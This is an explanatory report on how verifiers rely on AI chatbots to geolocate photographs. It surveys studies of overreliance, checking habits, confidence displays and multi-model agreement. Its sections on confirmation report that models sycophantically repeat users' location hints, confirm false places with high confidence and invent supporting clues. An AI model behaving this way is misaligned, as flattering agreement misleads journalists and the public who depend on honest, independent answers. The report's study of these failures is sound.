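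Explanations can also make people less likely to accept wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation should help if it makes checking much easier. They tested this with mazes, where an AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Others got the route in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves.

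Highlighting a route through a small maze saves little effort, because people can easily solve the maze themselves. It saves much more effort in a large maze, so the researchers expected it to reduce reliance on wrong answers most there. Their results supported the general idea that explanations reduce overreliance when they make answers easy enough to check.

A highlighted route is much better evidence than most explanations of a location, because it contains everything needed to show that the exit is wrong. An explanation such as "The roof tiles are typical of Portugal" could be true even if the photograph was taken in Spain. The nearest equivalent to the highlighted route in geolocation would be the photograph next to a street-level view of the suggested place, with the supposedly matching features marked on both.

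Easy access to evidence also seems to limit the harm from explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowd workers decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, with two evidence documents one click away. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, and explanations made no significant difference to these rates. But explanations did reduce checking, as 83% of people without a real explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

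So people can check less without making more mistakes, at least when the evidence is short and easy to reach. The experiment doesn't show whether a neat list of clues would also make verifiers less willing to spend an hour checking satellite images.

### Confidence and the look of the pin

Warren and colleagues also showed people a number for how certain the AI was. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often in both cases.

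Chatbots' stated confidence can mislead in the same way. CJR reports that some were confident when wrong and hedged when right. Their longer research modes made them less likely to decline to answer or express uncertainty, but not necessarily more likely to be correct. A newsroom can test how often a model is right when it says "very likely" by recording those answers for many photographs and comparing the suggested locations with the ones its staff later establish.

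How a tool displays a suggested position may also matter. Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, tested 32 people in augmented-reality headsets. Participants had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines in a building would get them a coffee soonest, given the walk and the queue. An AI recommended one. Depending on the condition, the machines appeared either on a flat map or at their real positions, visible through the walls.

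In each set of eight choices, three of the AI's suggestions were not the best option. People accepted an average of 1.41 of these with the see-through view and 0.72 with the map, but were equally confident in both conditions. With the map, 22 of the 32 people said they preferred to choose first and then consult the AI, whereas with the see-through view people often started from the AI's suggestion.

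The see-through view was harder to use even without the AI. Machines behind a wall looked close even when the walk to them was long, and people in the queues hid each other. The extra reliance may therefore come more from the difficulty of checking than from the realistic display. Choosing a coffee machine is also very different from identifying a street in a photograph. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with tools that immediately show the verifier a realistic 3D view of the suggested place.

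An ordinary map pin marks an exact point no matter how uncertain the model is. The median error in Anthropic's test was 37 kilometres, so half of the pins would be further than that from the true location. A shaded area based on the model's past errors would give a better idea of where to search.

### Turning reasons into claims to check

Talreja and colleagues' instructions to the champions are a good guide to what makes a reason usable. The champions had to describe a feature and then say where it occurs. For example, rather than just "this is an Austria bollard", they were to write that short roadside posts with a vertical reflector and a black cap are found in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries. A non-expert can look for the cap and the reflector, and can see from the list which countries are still possible.

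A verifier can rewrite a model's reasons in the same form by asking whether the feature is in the picture, where else it occurs, and whether it rules out the next most likely place. Applied to some of the mistakes above, this gives:

| The model's reason | What to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Venice Beach" on a shirt | Is the text fixed to the place, like a street sign? | No, so it is weak evidence |
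| A pub called the "Stags Head" | Is there only one? | No, there are pubs with that name in New Zealand and Cape Town |
| A sugar factory in Nag Hammadi | Does anything in the picture identify the factory? | No, only "a large factory" remains |
| Banana and cassava plants | Do they rule out neighbouring countries? | No, they also grow in Indonesia |

An AI's suggested reading of blurred text can make the letters seem clearer than they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro read faint marks on a Ukrainian bus stop as part of the name of a nearby town, a reading the researchers counted as made up. The verifier should write down which letters are legible before looking at the model's reading.

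Radu Casapu, one of the champions, shows how to use clues to rule places out. In an example from Georgia Tech, a house with a red hipped roof suggests Spain or Portugal to him, and trees like eucalyptus narrow this to northern Portugal or neighboring Galicia in Spain. He then chooses Galicia because the signposts are flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal. The signposts are the clue to check most carefully because his choice between the two countries depends on them.

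Asking the model for its second choice, with reasons, can help find the deciding clue. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people were less likely to follow the AI's low-confidence answers when they also saw reasons for its second choice, though their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. The model may invent those reasons too, so they need the same checks as the reasons for its first choice.

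Some reasons will still hold after this, but often in a weaker form. If only a type of roof and a kind of tree remain, the picture supports a region, but there is still no evidence for the street name in the model's answer.

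## Checking the suggested place independently

A place name from a model is only a candidate until someone checks it independently, using evidence that doesn't come from the model's answer, such as street-level imagery, a satellite view or a listing for a shop in the picture. This usually takes much longer than reading the answer, so people may do less of it once an AI has answered. Several experiments have recorded what people looked up, and most support this concern. Only one of the experiments used geolocation, and none tested professional verifiers.

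### Fewer searches for a street scene

In the geolocation experiment, Wazzan and colleagues compared a search engine with a chatbot. Participants played an open-source game called GeoGuess, in which they had two minutes to locate each of six Google Street View scenes, always shown in the same order. They could zoom in and move along the street before dropping a pin on a world map. A second screen showed either Microsoft's Bing search engine or Bing Chat, which was based on ChatGPT. A pin within a few kilometres of the right place earned 5,000 points.

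Five of the 60 recruits never used the tool on the second screen, so the researchers analysed the other 55:

| | Bing search | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 29 | 26 |
| Mean score per scene | 3,189 | 2,725 |
| Median score per scene | 4,712 | 3,637.5 |
| Queries per scene | 1.98 | 1.04 |
| Words per query | 4.19 | 6.06 |
| Rounds with more than one query, first to last scene | about 55% to 70% | about 20% to 55% |

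The difference in scores was statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.04). The groups did about equally well on the first four scenes. Both did badly on the last two, where the chatbot users fell further behind. Both groups reported using the same kinds of clues, mainly street and business names, so the gap probably came from how they used them.

Nobody opened the chatbot's "Learn more" links, which were the closest thing it offered to an independent check. This is hard to interpret, because Wazzan and colleagues didn't analyse how often the other group clicked on search results, and two minutes leaves little time for reading.

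The chatbot's weaker results could instead explain the whole pattern. For a scene containing the words "Camuzzi gas del sur", the search engine returned a map of Ushuaia, a remote city in Argentina, which more or less solved the task. The chatbot correctly identified a gas distributor in Argentina but gave no map. For "tritecnics", a company name in another scene, the search engine returned a map of Barcelona, while the chatbot couldn't interpret the word. One person asked the chatbot where in the world a street called "H. de Magallanes" was, but it found nothing, and the person scored 18 points. Someone who stops after a reply like that has given up on the tool rather than trusted it too much.

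The query counts have a similar problem. An average of 1.04 queries per round could include rounds with none as well as rounds with two or more. Chatbot users also asked more often as the scenes got harder, which may mean they didn't always accept the first reply.

The participants were students with an average age of 25, and the 2023 chatbot was never given the pictures. A verifier who uploads a photograph today gets an answer rather than a failed search, and this experiment can't show how people use such an answer.

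### Leaving the evidence unopened

People also left links unused in AI systems other than Bing Chat. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but the click rate was still only about 12%. Even so, most of the systems received average satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the students had been asked to judge accuracy, which most chatbot users don't set out to do.

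Much stronger evidence comes from a task with video. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people in the United States and Britain questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympics and the Titan submersible. The answer to each question was in one of three videos, none longer than five minutes. Some people had only the videos, while others could also question an AI that had processed them.

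The researchers logged whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. According to totals calculated from their published counts, people without AI watched it for 75% of the questions and people with AI for 45%. People with AI asked the AI without opening the relevant video for 42% of the questions. For only about 11%, they asked the AI first and then watched the relevant part, which is the closest equivalent to an independent check.

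People whose AI stayed helpful throughout also relied on it more with practice. They answered 37% of the questions about the longer videos from the AI alone in the first round, 50% in the second and 59% in the third.

In the third round, the researchers secretly switched some people to an AI that gave plausible wrong answers. Some of them seem to have noticed. The switched group checked the AI against the video on 15.7% of questions about short videos, compared with 7.9% for people who still had the helpful AI. For longer videos, the rates were 13.8% and 9.9%. But most answers went unchecked, and people who hadn't watched the relevant part got only about 20% of the questions right. Those who had watched it did much better, but still scored 5 to 9 percentage points below similar people without AI. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition.

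People chose whether to watch the video, so those who watched may have been more accurate partly because they were more careful. The evidence that having an AI reduced watching is stronger, because people were randomly assigned to have one or not.

It was reasonable for people to skip the video. The helpful AI's replies were correct between 84% and 97% of the time, depending on the round and condition, and by the third round it was saving people over a third of their time on the longer videos. But they could notice the switch only by continuing to check a tool that had usually been right.

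The participants were paid crowd workers. Journalists have more reason to check, because they may have to publish a correction if they get a location wrong. But the participants knew that the answer was in one of three short videos, while a verifier may search satellite imagery for an afternoon without knowing whether the right place is in the search area. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

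The way a tool displays its uncertainty can also discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or open links that came with the answers. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw a score for each word, and a comparison group saw none.

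People shown a score for each step did less outside checking, and people shown a score for each word agreed with the AI more often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. A geolocation tool that put a percentage next to each clue ("roof tiles, 85%; road markings, 70%") might have the same effect, because the clues would look as if somebody had already assessed them one by one. In this experiment, the model itself produced the step scores.

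### When people do confirm the answer

People check more when the evidence is already in front of them. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension for checking statistical claims in articles and watched 22 people use it on an article about the film industry. The data behind the article was already loaded, and participants could ask for an automatic verdict, question a chatbot, look through the data table or build their own charts.

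Nine people started with the AI and then confirmed its answer by hand, the most common pattern the researchers saw. Six worked by hand first and used the AI as a supplement, and four ran both side by side. On 55 occasions, someone got an automatic verdict and then built a chart to check it.

This is encouraging, but their checks didn't always catch the AI's mistakes. The researchers had planted six claims in the article, and they compared the verdicts on them with the right answers:

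| Type of claim | AI's verdict correct | Participant's verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Overall, participants were right 76% of the time and the AI 71%. Their average confidence was 6.35 out of 7.

Most of the errors on misleading claims involved a single sentence that used a correct statistic, that dramas have the highest average rating, to claim that audiences prefer serious storytelling. A chart of the ratings confirms the statistic but doesn't test the claim about audiences. A verifier makes a similar mistake by confirming that a photograph shows terracotta roofs and then accepting the model's choice of Portugal.

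The participants were probably more diligent than usual. They knew the researchers were studying how they verified claims, and they had to explain their reasoning aloud over a video call. They also used AI nearly every day and were comfortable with charts. One participant who found charting too mentally demanding avoided it and relied on the AI tools. Similarly, verifiers who find satellite imagery hard to read may be the least able to check a suggested place independently, even if they would benefit most from doing so. The study had no comparison group without access to AI, so it can't show whether the AI reduced checking overall.

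Making a check easier may help more than reminding people to do it. Irons and colleagues found that people given three relevant passages instead of a whole article judged the AI's answers about as well, and faster. The equivalent for geolocation would be a tool that shows the photograph beside street-level imagery of the suggested place and of the next most likely one.

### What workers say about their own checking

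Surveys cover real jobs, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to report. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically during 59% of them.

Each extra point of confidence that the AI could do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of participants reporting any critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included confidence about the particular task. If verifiers are similar, their view of how well AI locates photographs may matter more than their scepticism of AI in general.

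In their written answers, 114 of the 319 described comparing the AI's output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the sources it cited. Forty-four blamed a lack of time for not thinking critically. Fifty-eight said the AI's answers were difficult to inspect, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough. Eleven said that thinking critically wasn't part of their job, including one who wrote marketing campaigns and left verification to another part of the team. An investigator who expects an editor to check the location could easily reason the same way.

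The survey counted tasks such as rewording a prompt and fixing the tone of an email as "critical thinking", so the 59% isn't a rate of fact-checking. Lee and colleagues also found that participants sometimes confused less effort on the task with less effort on critical thinking. They say their analysis doesn't establish cause. People may check less because they trust the AI, or they may trust it for tasks where checking has rarely turned up a problem.

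### Paste the image and move on

In his ShadowDragon essay on the collapse of critical thinking, Nico Dekens describes the same change among investigators. Analysts used to open a blurry image in several tools, rotate it, look for metadata, crop it to the landmarks and run several reverse image searches. Now, he writes, they paste it into an AI tool, "read the suggested location, and move on."

The version on ShadowDragon's site dates from February 2026, but the essay was already circulating in April 2025, when chatbots were much worse at geolocation. Dekens says he has seen the decline firsthand and that he uses AI every day. He doesn't say how many analysts or cases he has in mind.

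He relies heavily on the survey by Lee and colleagues and overstates it. He writes that high trust in AI "consistently led to" less critical thinking, although the survey only found an association. He also calls the participants experienced professionals, but they worked in many occupations and 72% of them were under 35. One reader objected in 2025 that people who let AI think for them may never have been careful thinkers. The survey can't rule this out, since it didn't follow anyone over time.

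To illustrate the danger, Dekens imagines an analyst who uploads a photograph of a protest and asks an AI where it was taken. The AI's answer is Paris, near the Place de la République. This sounds right, so the analyst moves on and misses the Belgian signs, the unfamiliar licence plates and the architecture that doesn't fit. Dekens presents this as a plausible scenario, not a documented case.

The essay ends with a checklist of ten questions. In paraphrase, they ask whether the investigator:

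1. traced the AI's output to an original source
2. consulted sources other than AI before accepting the answer
3. challenged the answer with a rival hypothesis or a different model
4. compared the information across at least two sources curated by people
5. did at least one task by hand before accepting the AI's version
6. identified the answer's unstated assumptions
7. treated the AI as a partner in thinking and not as a source of truth
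8. deliberately slowed down to compare and double-check
9. asked what they were trusting without having verified it
10. told the reader how they had used AI

No one seems to have tested whether this list prevents mistakes. The fifth question resembles making a first guess before seeing the answer, which experiments only partly support. The tenth helps readers judge the work, but it comes too late to improve the check.

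A bigger problem is that an investigator can honestly answer yes to most of the questions and still publish "Paris". Suppose the investigator spends 20 minutes comparing the façades with two architectural guides to Paris and finds a good match. The investigator can then answer yes to questions 2, 4, 5 and 8. But if the same façades are common in Brussels, the match does very little to show that the photograph was taken in Paris. Question 3 is the most useful here because it brings in the rival place. Elsewhere in the essay, Dekens suggests finding one contradiction to the AI's answer before accepting it, which would also send the investigator back to the parts of the photograph the AI didn't mention.

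### Paris or Brussels

A made-up example shows how much the choice of check can matter. Suppose the only candidates are Paris and Brussels and, based on the AI's record on similar photographs, its answer makes Paris four times as likely as Brussels. The probability of Paris is then 80%.

The AI suggests Paris because the shop signs are in French and the façades look Parisian. The verifier confirms that both clues are in the photograph. But Brussels also has French shop signs, and some of its streets have similar façades. Suppose this combination appears in 90% of comparable photographs from Paris and 75% of those from Brussels. It is then 90 ÷ 75 = 1.2 times as likely in Paris. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 raises them from 4:1 to 4.8:1, or about 83%.

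Then the verifier zooms in on a parked car, which the AI didn't mention, and finds a Belgian licence plate. Suppose a plate like this is 50 times as likely to appear in a photograph from Brussels as in one from Paris. Dividing 4.8 by 50 gives odds of 0.096 to 1, and the probability of Paris falls to about 9%.

| Evidence | Effect on the odds for Paris | Odds, Paris to Brussels | Probability of Paris |
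|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | starting point | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| French shop signs and similar façades | × 1.2 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| Belgian licence plate | ÷ 50 | 0.096 to 1 | 9% |

Checking only the clues that the AI listed can therefore feel thorough but provide little evidence. When the verifier confirmed every clue on the list, the probability that the suggested place was correct rose by three percentage points, but looking at a car lowered it by 74 points.

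Even the three points may be too many. The AI presumably chose Paris partly because of the signs and façades, so treating them as confirmation counts the same evidence twice. Clues of this kind also tend to overlap. A French bakery sign, pharmacy sign and protest banner mostly repeat the fact that people there speak French. Even if such clues were independent and each multiplied the odds by 1.2, it would take 13 of them to bring the odds back to even after the licence plate.

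The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 50. If a Belgian plate were only ten times as likely in Brussels, the probability of Paris would still fall to 32%, and any factor above 4.8 makes Brussels more likely than Paris. The factor could be smaller than it looks, though, if the plate is blurred or the car belongs to Belgians who drove to Paris for the protest. Ten plates on cars that arrived together also wouldn't be ten independent pieces of evidence.

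The calculation also assumes that Paris and Brussels are the only candidates. Lille has French signs too, and it is close enough to the border that a Belgian car there is unremarkable. Liège and Namur are also possible, since both are French-speaking cities in Belgium. The plate is a strong reason to doubt Paris, but it doesn't establish Brussels, so a verifier who replaces Paris with Brussels still has an unchecked answer.

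It makes sense to start with the features that would differ most if the runner-up were correct. An official street-name sign is much more useful than a shop sign for telling Paris from Brussels, because street signs in Brussels give the name in both French and Dutch. Police uniforms and bus liveries would also help. Street-name signs may still help tell Paris from Lille, but the language on them won't.

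Street-level imagery is usually the most decisive check, although a match establishes much more than a failed search does. If the roofline, window spacing and lamp post positions all match one corner of the Place de la République, the location is close to settled, because hardly anywhere else would fit as well. If nothing around the square matches, the verifier can probably rule out the square, because it has a limited number of places to stand. The photograph could still show any of thousands of other streets in Paris, so the note in the file should read "not the Place de la République" and leave the city open until there is other evidence.

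## Asking a chatbot to confirm a location

A verifier who already suspects where a video was filmed can ask a chatbot to confirm it. Suppose a caption says a video shows Aleppo, and the verifier writes, "I think this is Aleppo. Is that right?" The chatbot agrees and mentions the pale stone and flat roofs. Because the question named Aleppo, the chatbot may only have repeated the verifier's suspicion and added clues that fit it, even though its answer appears to be a second source alongside the caption.

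### How agreement turns into evidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes this loop mathematically. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes.) A person forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with examples chosen to fit the hypothesis, and the person treats them as ordinary evidence. Even someone who reasons perfectly will become increasingly confident, although nothing has tested the hypothesis since it was formed. Averaged over all the hypotheses people might start with, the exchange brings them no closer to the truth.

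In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated their best guess and their confidence in it, and an AI showed them further examples. Among those with an ordinary chatbot, only 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Among those who saw random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points.

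Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and is shown 8-10-12 has seen a confirming example that also fits the real rule. Similarly, the pale stone may really be in the video. Unlike these participants, however, a verifier can look at the rest of the picture.

People can slant their questions without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people's search terms leaned slightly towards what they already believed on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy. When people searched for the health effects of a food they had chosen, only 8% said they were trying to confirm a belief. ChatGPT's answers to slanted questions also shifted readers' beliefs in the direction of the slant, even though the answers acknowledged the other side.

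### When the hint becomes the answer

*GeoContext*, published in September 2026, measured how five models use a suggested place. It covers 109 sites in 30 cities. In one task, the models had to say where a photograph was taken after reading a sentence such as "I took this photo near X." The hint was always true but imprecise, since X was 0.5 to 6 km from the site.

*GeoContext* calls 65 of the sites illegible, meaning the models usually couldn't get within a kilometre of them without a hint. To measure the hint's effect, the researchers divided the error in the model's answer by the hint's distance from the site. Repeating the hint gives a ratio of 1. At illegible sites, the median ratio was 1.00 for hints up to 3 km away and 0.90 for more distant ones. At the 44 legible sites, the median ranged from 0.69 for the nearest hints to 0.24 for the most distant.

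At illegible sites, the typical answer was no more accurate than the user's hint, but only 29.6% of answers named the hinted place. Others may have named a different place about as far from the site. The researchers' conclusion that the models simply repeat the hint at these sites is therefore a little too strong. The models also had to name a place even if they had no idea, which probably encouraged repetition.

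The models repeated distant hints almost as often as near ones (24.6% against 27.4%), so distant hints did more damage. Near hints helped the weaker models, but at legible sites they made Gemini 3.6 Flash less accurate by an estimated 8 percentage points.

These hints were all true, but a verifier's suspicion may be wrong. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested how models respond to users' mistaken beliefs, though without photographs. All three models sometimes gave a wrong answer that matched the user's mistake.

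### What a "yes" is worth

The other task in *GeoContext* is closer to asking for confirmation. The models received a photograph and the name of a place, and had to determine whether the photograph was taken within 150 metres of it. In the false claims, the place was between 150 metres and 6 km away.

The share of correct answers would be a misleading score here, because a model that always says no gets every false claim right. The researchers therefore separated how well a model tells true claims from false ones, called d′ ("d-prime"), from how readily it says yes, called response bias. If *H* is the share of true claims the model accepts and *F* is the share of false claims it accepts:

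d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model accepts true and false claims equally often, and a d′ of 1 is the usual threshold for a useful ability to tell them apart. A negative bias means the model leans towards answering yes.

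Two models can be equally good at telling true claims from false ones and still score very differently on the same test. In an invented example, model A accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones, so its d′ is 1 − 0 = 1 and its bias is −0.5. Model B accepts 50% of true claims and 16% of false ones, so its d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1 and its bias is +0.5. On a test with 90 true claims and 10 false ones, A would get about 81 right and B about 53.

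The real models differed in both respects:

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′, false place 150–300 m away | d′, false place 3–6 km away | False acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.68 | 2.36 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.32 | 1.95 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.24 | 1.07 | 99.5% |
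| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.51 | 1.13 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.82 | 65.0% |

No model reached a d′ of 1 when the false place was 150 to 300 metres away. Gemini scored well above 1 once the false place was at least 300 metres away, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not reach 1 at any distance. The models were using the pictures to some extent, since they accepted only 5% of claims when the researchers swapped in a photograph from another continent.

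Across all five models, 83.8% of false acceptances came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. A newsroom therefore couldn't filter out most of these mistakes by discarding answers with lower confidence, except perhaps with Claude Opus 5.

The published d′ and bias figures also imply that Gemini accepted about 93% of true claims and 79% of false claims that were off by 150 to 300 metres. If a verifier thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or off by that much, a "yes" from Gemini should raise the probability that it's true from 50% to 54% (93 ÷ (93 + 79)). If the alternative is that the claim is off by 3 to 6 km, a "yes" should raise it to about 83%.

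Claude Opus 5 rejected more than half of the true claims, but its "yes" is more reliable at that distance. It accepted only about 2% of those distant false claims, so a claim it accepts has about a 96% probability of being true. This figure is rough because the researchers ran it on fewer trials than the other models. A model's "yes" can therefore help to confirm the district, but it is almost no help in confirming the exact street corner.

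These findings all come from English prompts and street-level photographs of dense city centres, mostly in tourist destinations. Newer models may do better, but footage of a bombed suburb may be harder to locate.

### Warnings and checklists in the prompt

*GeoContext* tried two ways to make models rely less on the hint. One was to warn the models that the user's location might be inaccurate and tell them to rely mainly on the image. This reduced the share of answers that repeated the hint from 29.4% to 21.0% at illegible sites and from 18.7% to 12.6% at legible ones. But accuracy improved only at legible sites, by 3.9 percentage points, because the images of illegible sites gave the models little else to go on. The warning also made answers slightly less precise.

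The other was a checklist. Before answering, the model had to describe the infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain in the picture, or write "not visible" for any it couldn't see. The researchers tried this with three models at 18 sites and found no clear improvement in accuracy at either kind of site. The models did fill in the checklist, so a list of evidence in a chatbot's answer doesn't show that the model used that evidence to choose the location.

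The researchers didn't try the warning or the checklist on the yes-or-no task, so it isn't clear whether either would prevent false confirmations.

### Asking several models

Dekens's checklist suggests challenging an answer with a different model. If the second model disagrees, the verifier has a reason to look again. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the two models may have learned from many of the same web pages and captioned photographs and so may make the same mistake. In Anthropic's test, for example, two models both connected the Stags Head in Cape Town with the same pub in New Zealand.

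Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.25, the average Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, both accept 2.1%, about four times as many. If the weaker model shares all of the better model's mistakes, both accept 5%, and using the weaker model as a second opinion catches none of those mistakes.

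Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also read judgements from the internal activity of 15 models. The errors in these judgements were less correlated between model families than within them, but pairs from different families accepted the same false claim about as often as pairs from the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so using more accurate models may not solve the problem either.

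Adding more models brings diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to by dividing the number of models by 1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation. Its nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Three models with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7.

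A majority vote among models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Those were multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong answers to choose from. A photograph could come from thousands of towns, so two models are very unlikely to name the same wrong one by chance. If both independently name a small town, their agreement is worth taking seriously. But the same shop sign might have misled them both, or the verifier might have put the town's name in both prompts.

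Asking one model repeatedly provides even weaker confirmation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined GPT-4.1's answers to hard science questions, each asked 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but newer ones can also repeat the same mistake.

### How people respond to several AIs

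In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how advice from several AIs affects people's decisions. The 348 participants, recruited on a Japanese crowdsourcing site, predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. None of these tasks involved locations. For each of 50 cases, participants made a first guess, saw advice with explanations from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer.

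The AIs were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Accuracy was significantly higher with three AIs than with one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% against 64%), but not in the reoffending task. Accuracy with five AIs was not significantly higher than with one in any of the three tasks.

The more interesting result is what happened when the AIs agreed. Tsuchiya and Baba used two measures of appropriate reliance. One is how often people who started with a wrong answer switched when the AI majority was right. The other is how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the majority was wrong. With three AIs, the results were:

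| Task | Switched to right advice, AIs unanimous | Switched to right advice, AIs split | Kept right answer, AIs unanimous | Kept right answer, AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous AI advice made people more confident and more likely to accept a correction, but also more likely to abandon a right answer. One dissenting AI made people more willing to keep their own answer, although a three-to-two split among five AIs did not improve accuracy.

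Unanimous panels were right more often than split ones, so following them was often sensible. The researchers didn't assign agreement at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, a verifier who correctly doubts a location may find three matching chatbot answers hard to resist, and those answers could all be based on the same misleading clue.

### Choosing the question

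A verifier can ask a chatbot a neutral question ("Where was this taken?"), name a candidate ("Was this taken in Aleppo?") or ask for evidence against a candidate ("What in this picture doesn't fit Aleppo?"). *GeoContext* tested neutral questions and named candidates on photographs, but in separate tasks, so its results don't show which works better for verifiers. No one seems to have tested asking for evidence against a location.

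If the verifier does name a candidate location, the wording matters. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) gave three models debatable claims as either questions or statements. The models showed almost no sycophancy when replying to questions and much more when replying to statements, especially when the user sounded certain. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), telling models not to be sycophantic backfired, making Llama more agreeable and two Claude models too quick to disagree.

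Phrasing a request as a question doesn't make it neutral if the verifier has already revealed a preference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal choices such as naming a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement by 24 percentage points. Sounding unsure didn't reduce agreement, since "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". These choices had no correct answer, so the effect could be smaller for a question about a street visible in an image.

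The closest evidence on asking a chatbot for objections comes from the number-rule experiment. In it, 14.1% of people found the rule when the AI deliberately gave examples that contradicted their guesses, compared with 5.9% with the ordinary chatbot and 29.5% with random examples. If this carries over to photographs, a verifier should start with a neutral question in a new chat, without the caption or the suspected place, and save the answer before naming any candidate location.

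The verifier can then ask the chatbot what doesn't fit the candidate location. Its objections may be made up, just as its supporting clues can be, so a foreign licence plate should count against Aleppo only if the verifier can find it in the picture.

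## How anchoring on reverse image search results compares

Verifiers used reverse image search long before they could ask a model for a location, and its results can anchor them too. The search returns pages that contain copies of a picture or similar pictures. If one of those pages has a false caption or shows a similar street in another town, the verifier may start from the wrong location, as they might with a model's answer.

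### Matching a picture and inferring a place

Search tools such as Google's and TinEye turn an image's colours, shapes, textures and patterns into a digital fingerprint and look for similar fingerprints in their databases, as CJR explains. Google separates exact matches, which are the same or nearly the same image, from visual matches, which only look similar. An exact match can establish a location if it leads to a reliable caption, such as one from the agency whose photographer took the picture, while a visual match only adds another candidate location.

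Most of the chatbots that CJR tested in 2025 described the picture in words and then searched for the words, which is much less precise than searching with the picture. One chatbot attributed a photograph of a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco to the early weeks of the war in Ukraine, since "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits pictures from both. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an AI agent that submits the picture itself to search engines to avoid this problem.

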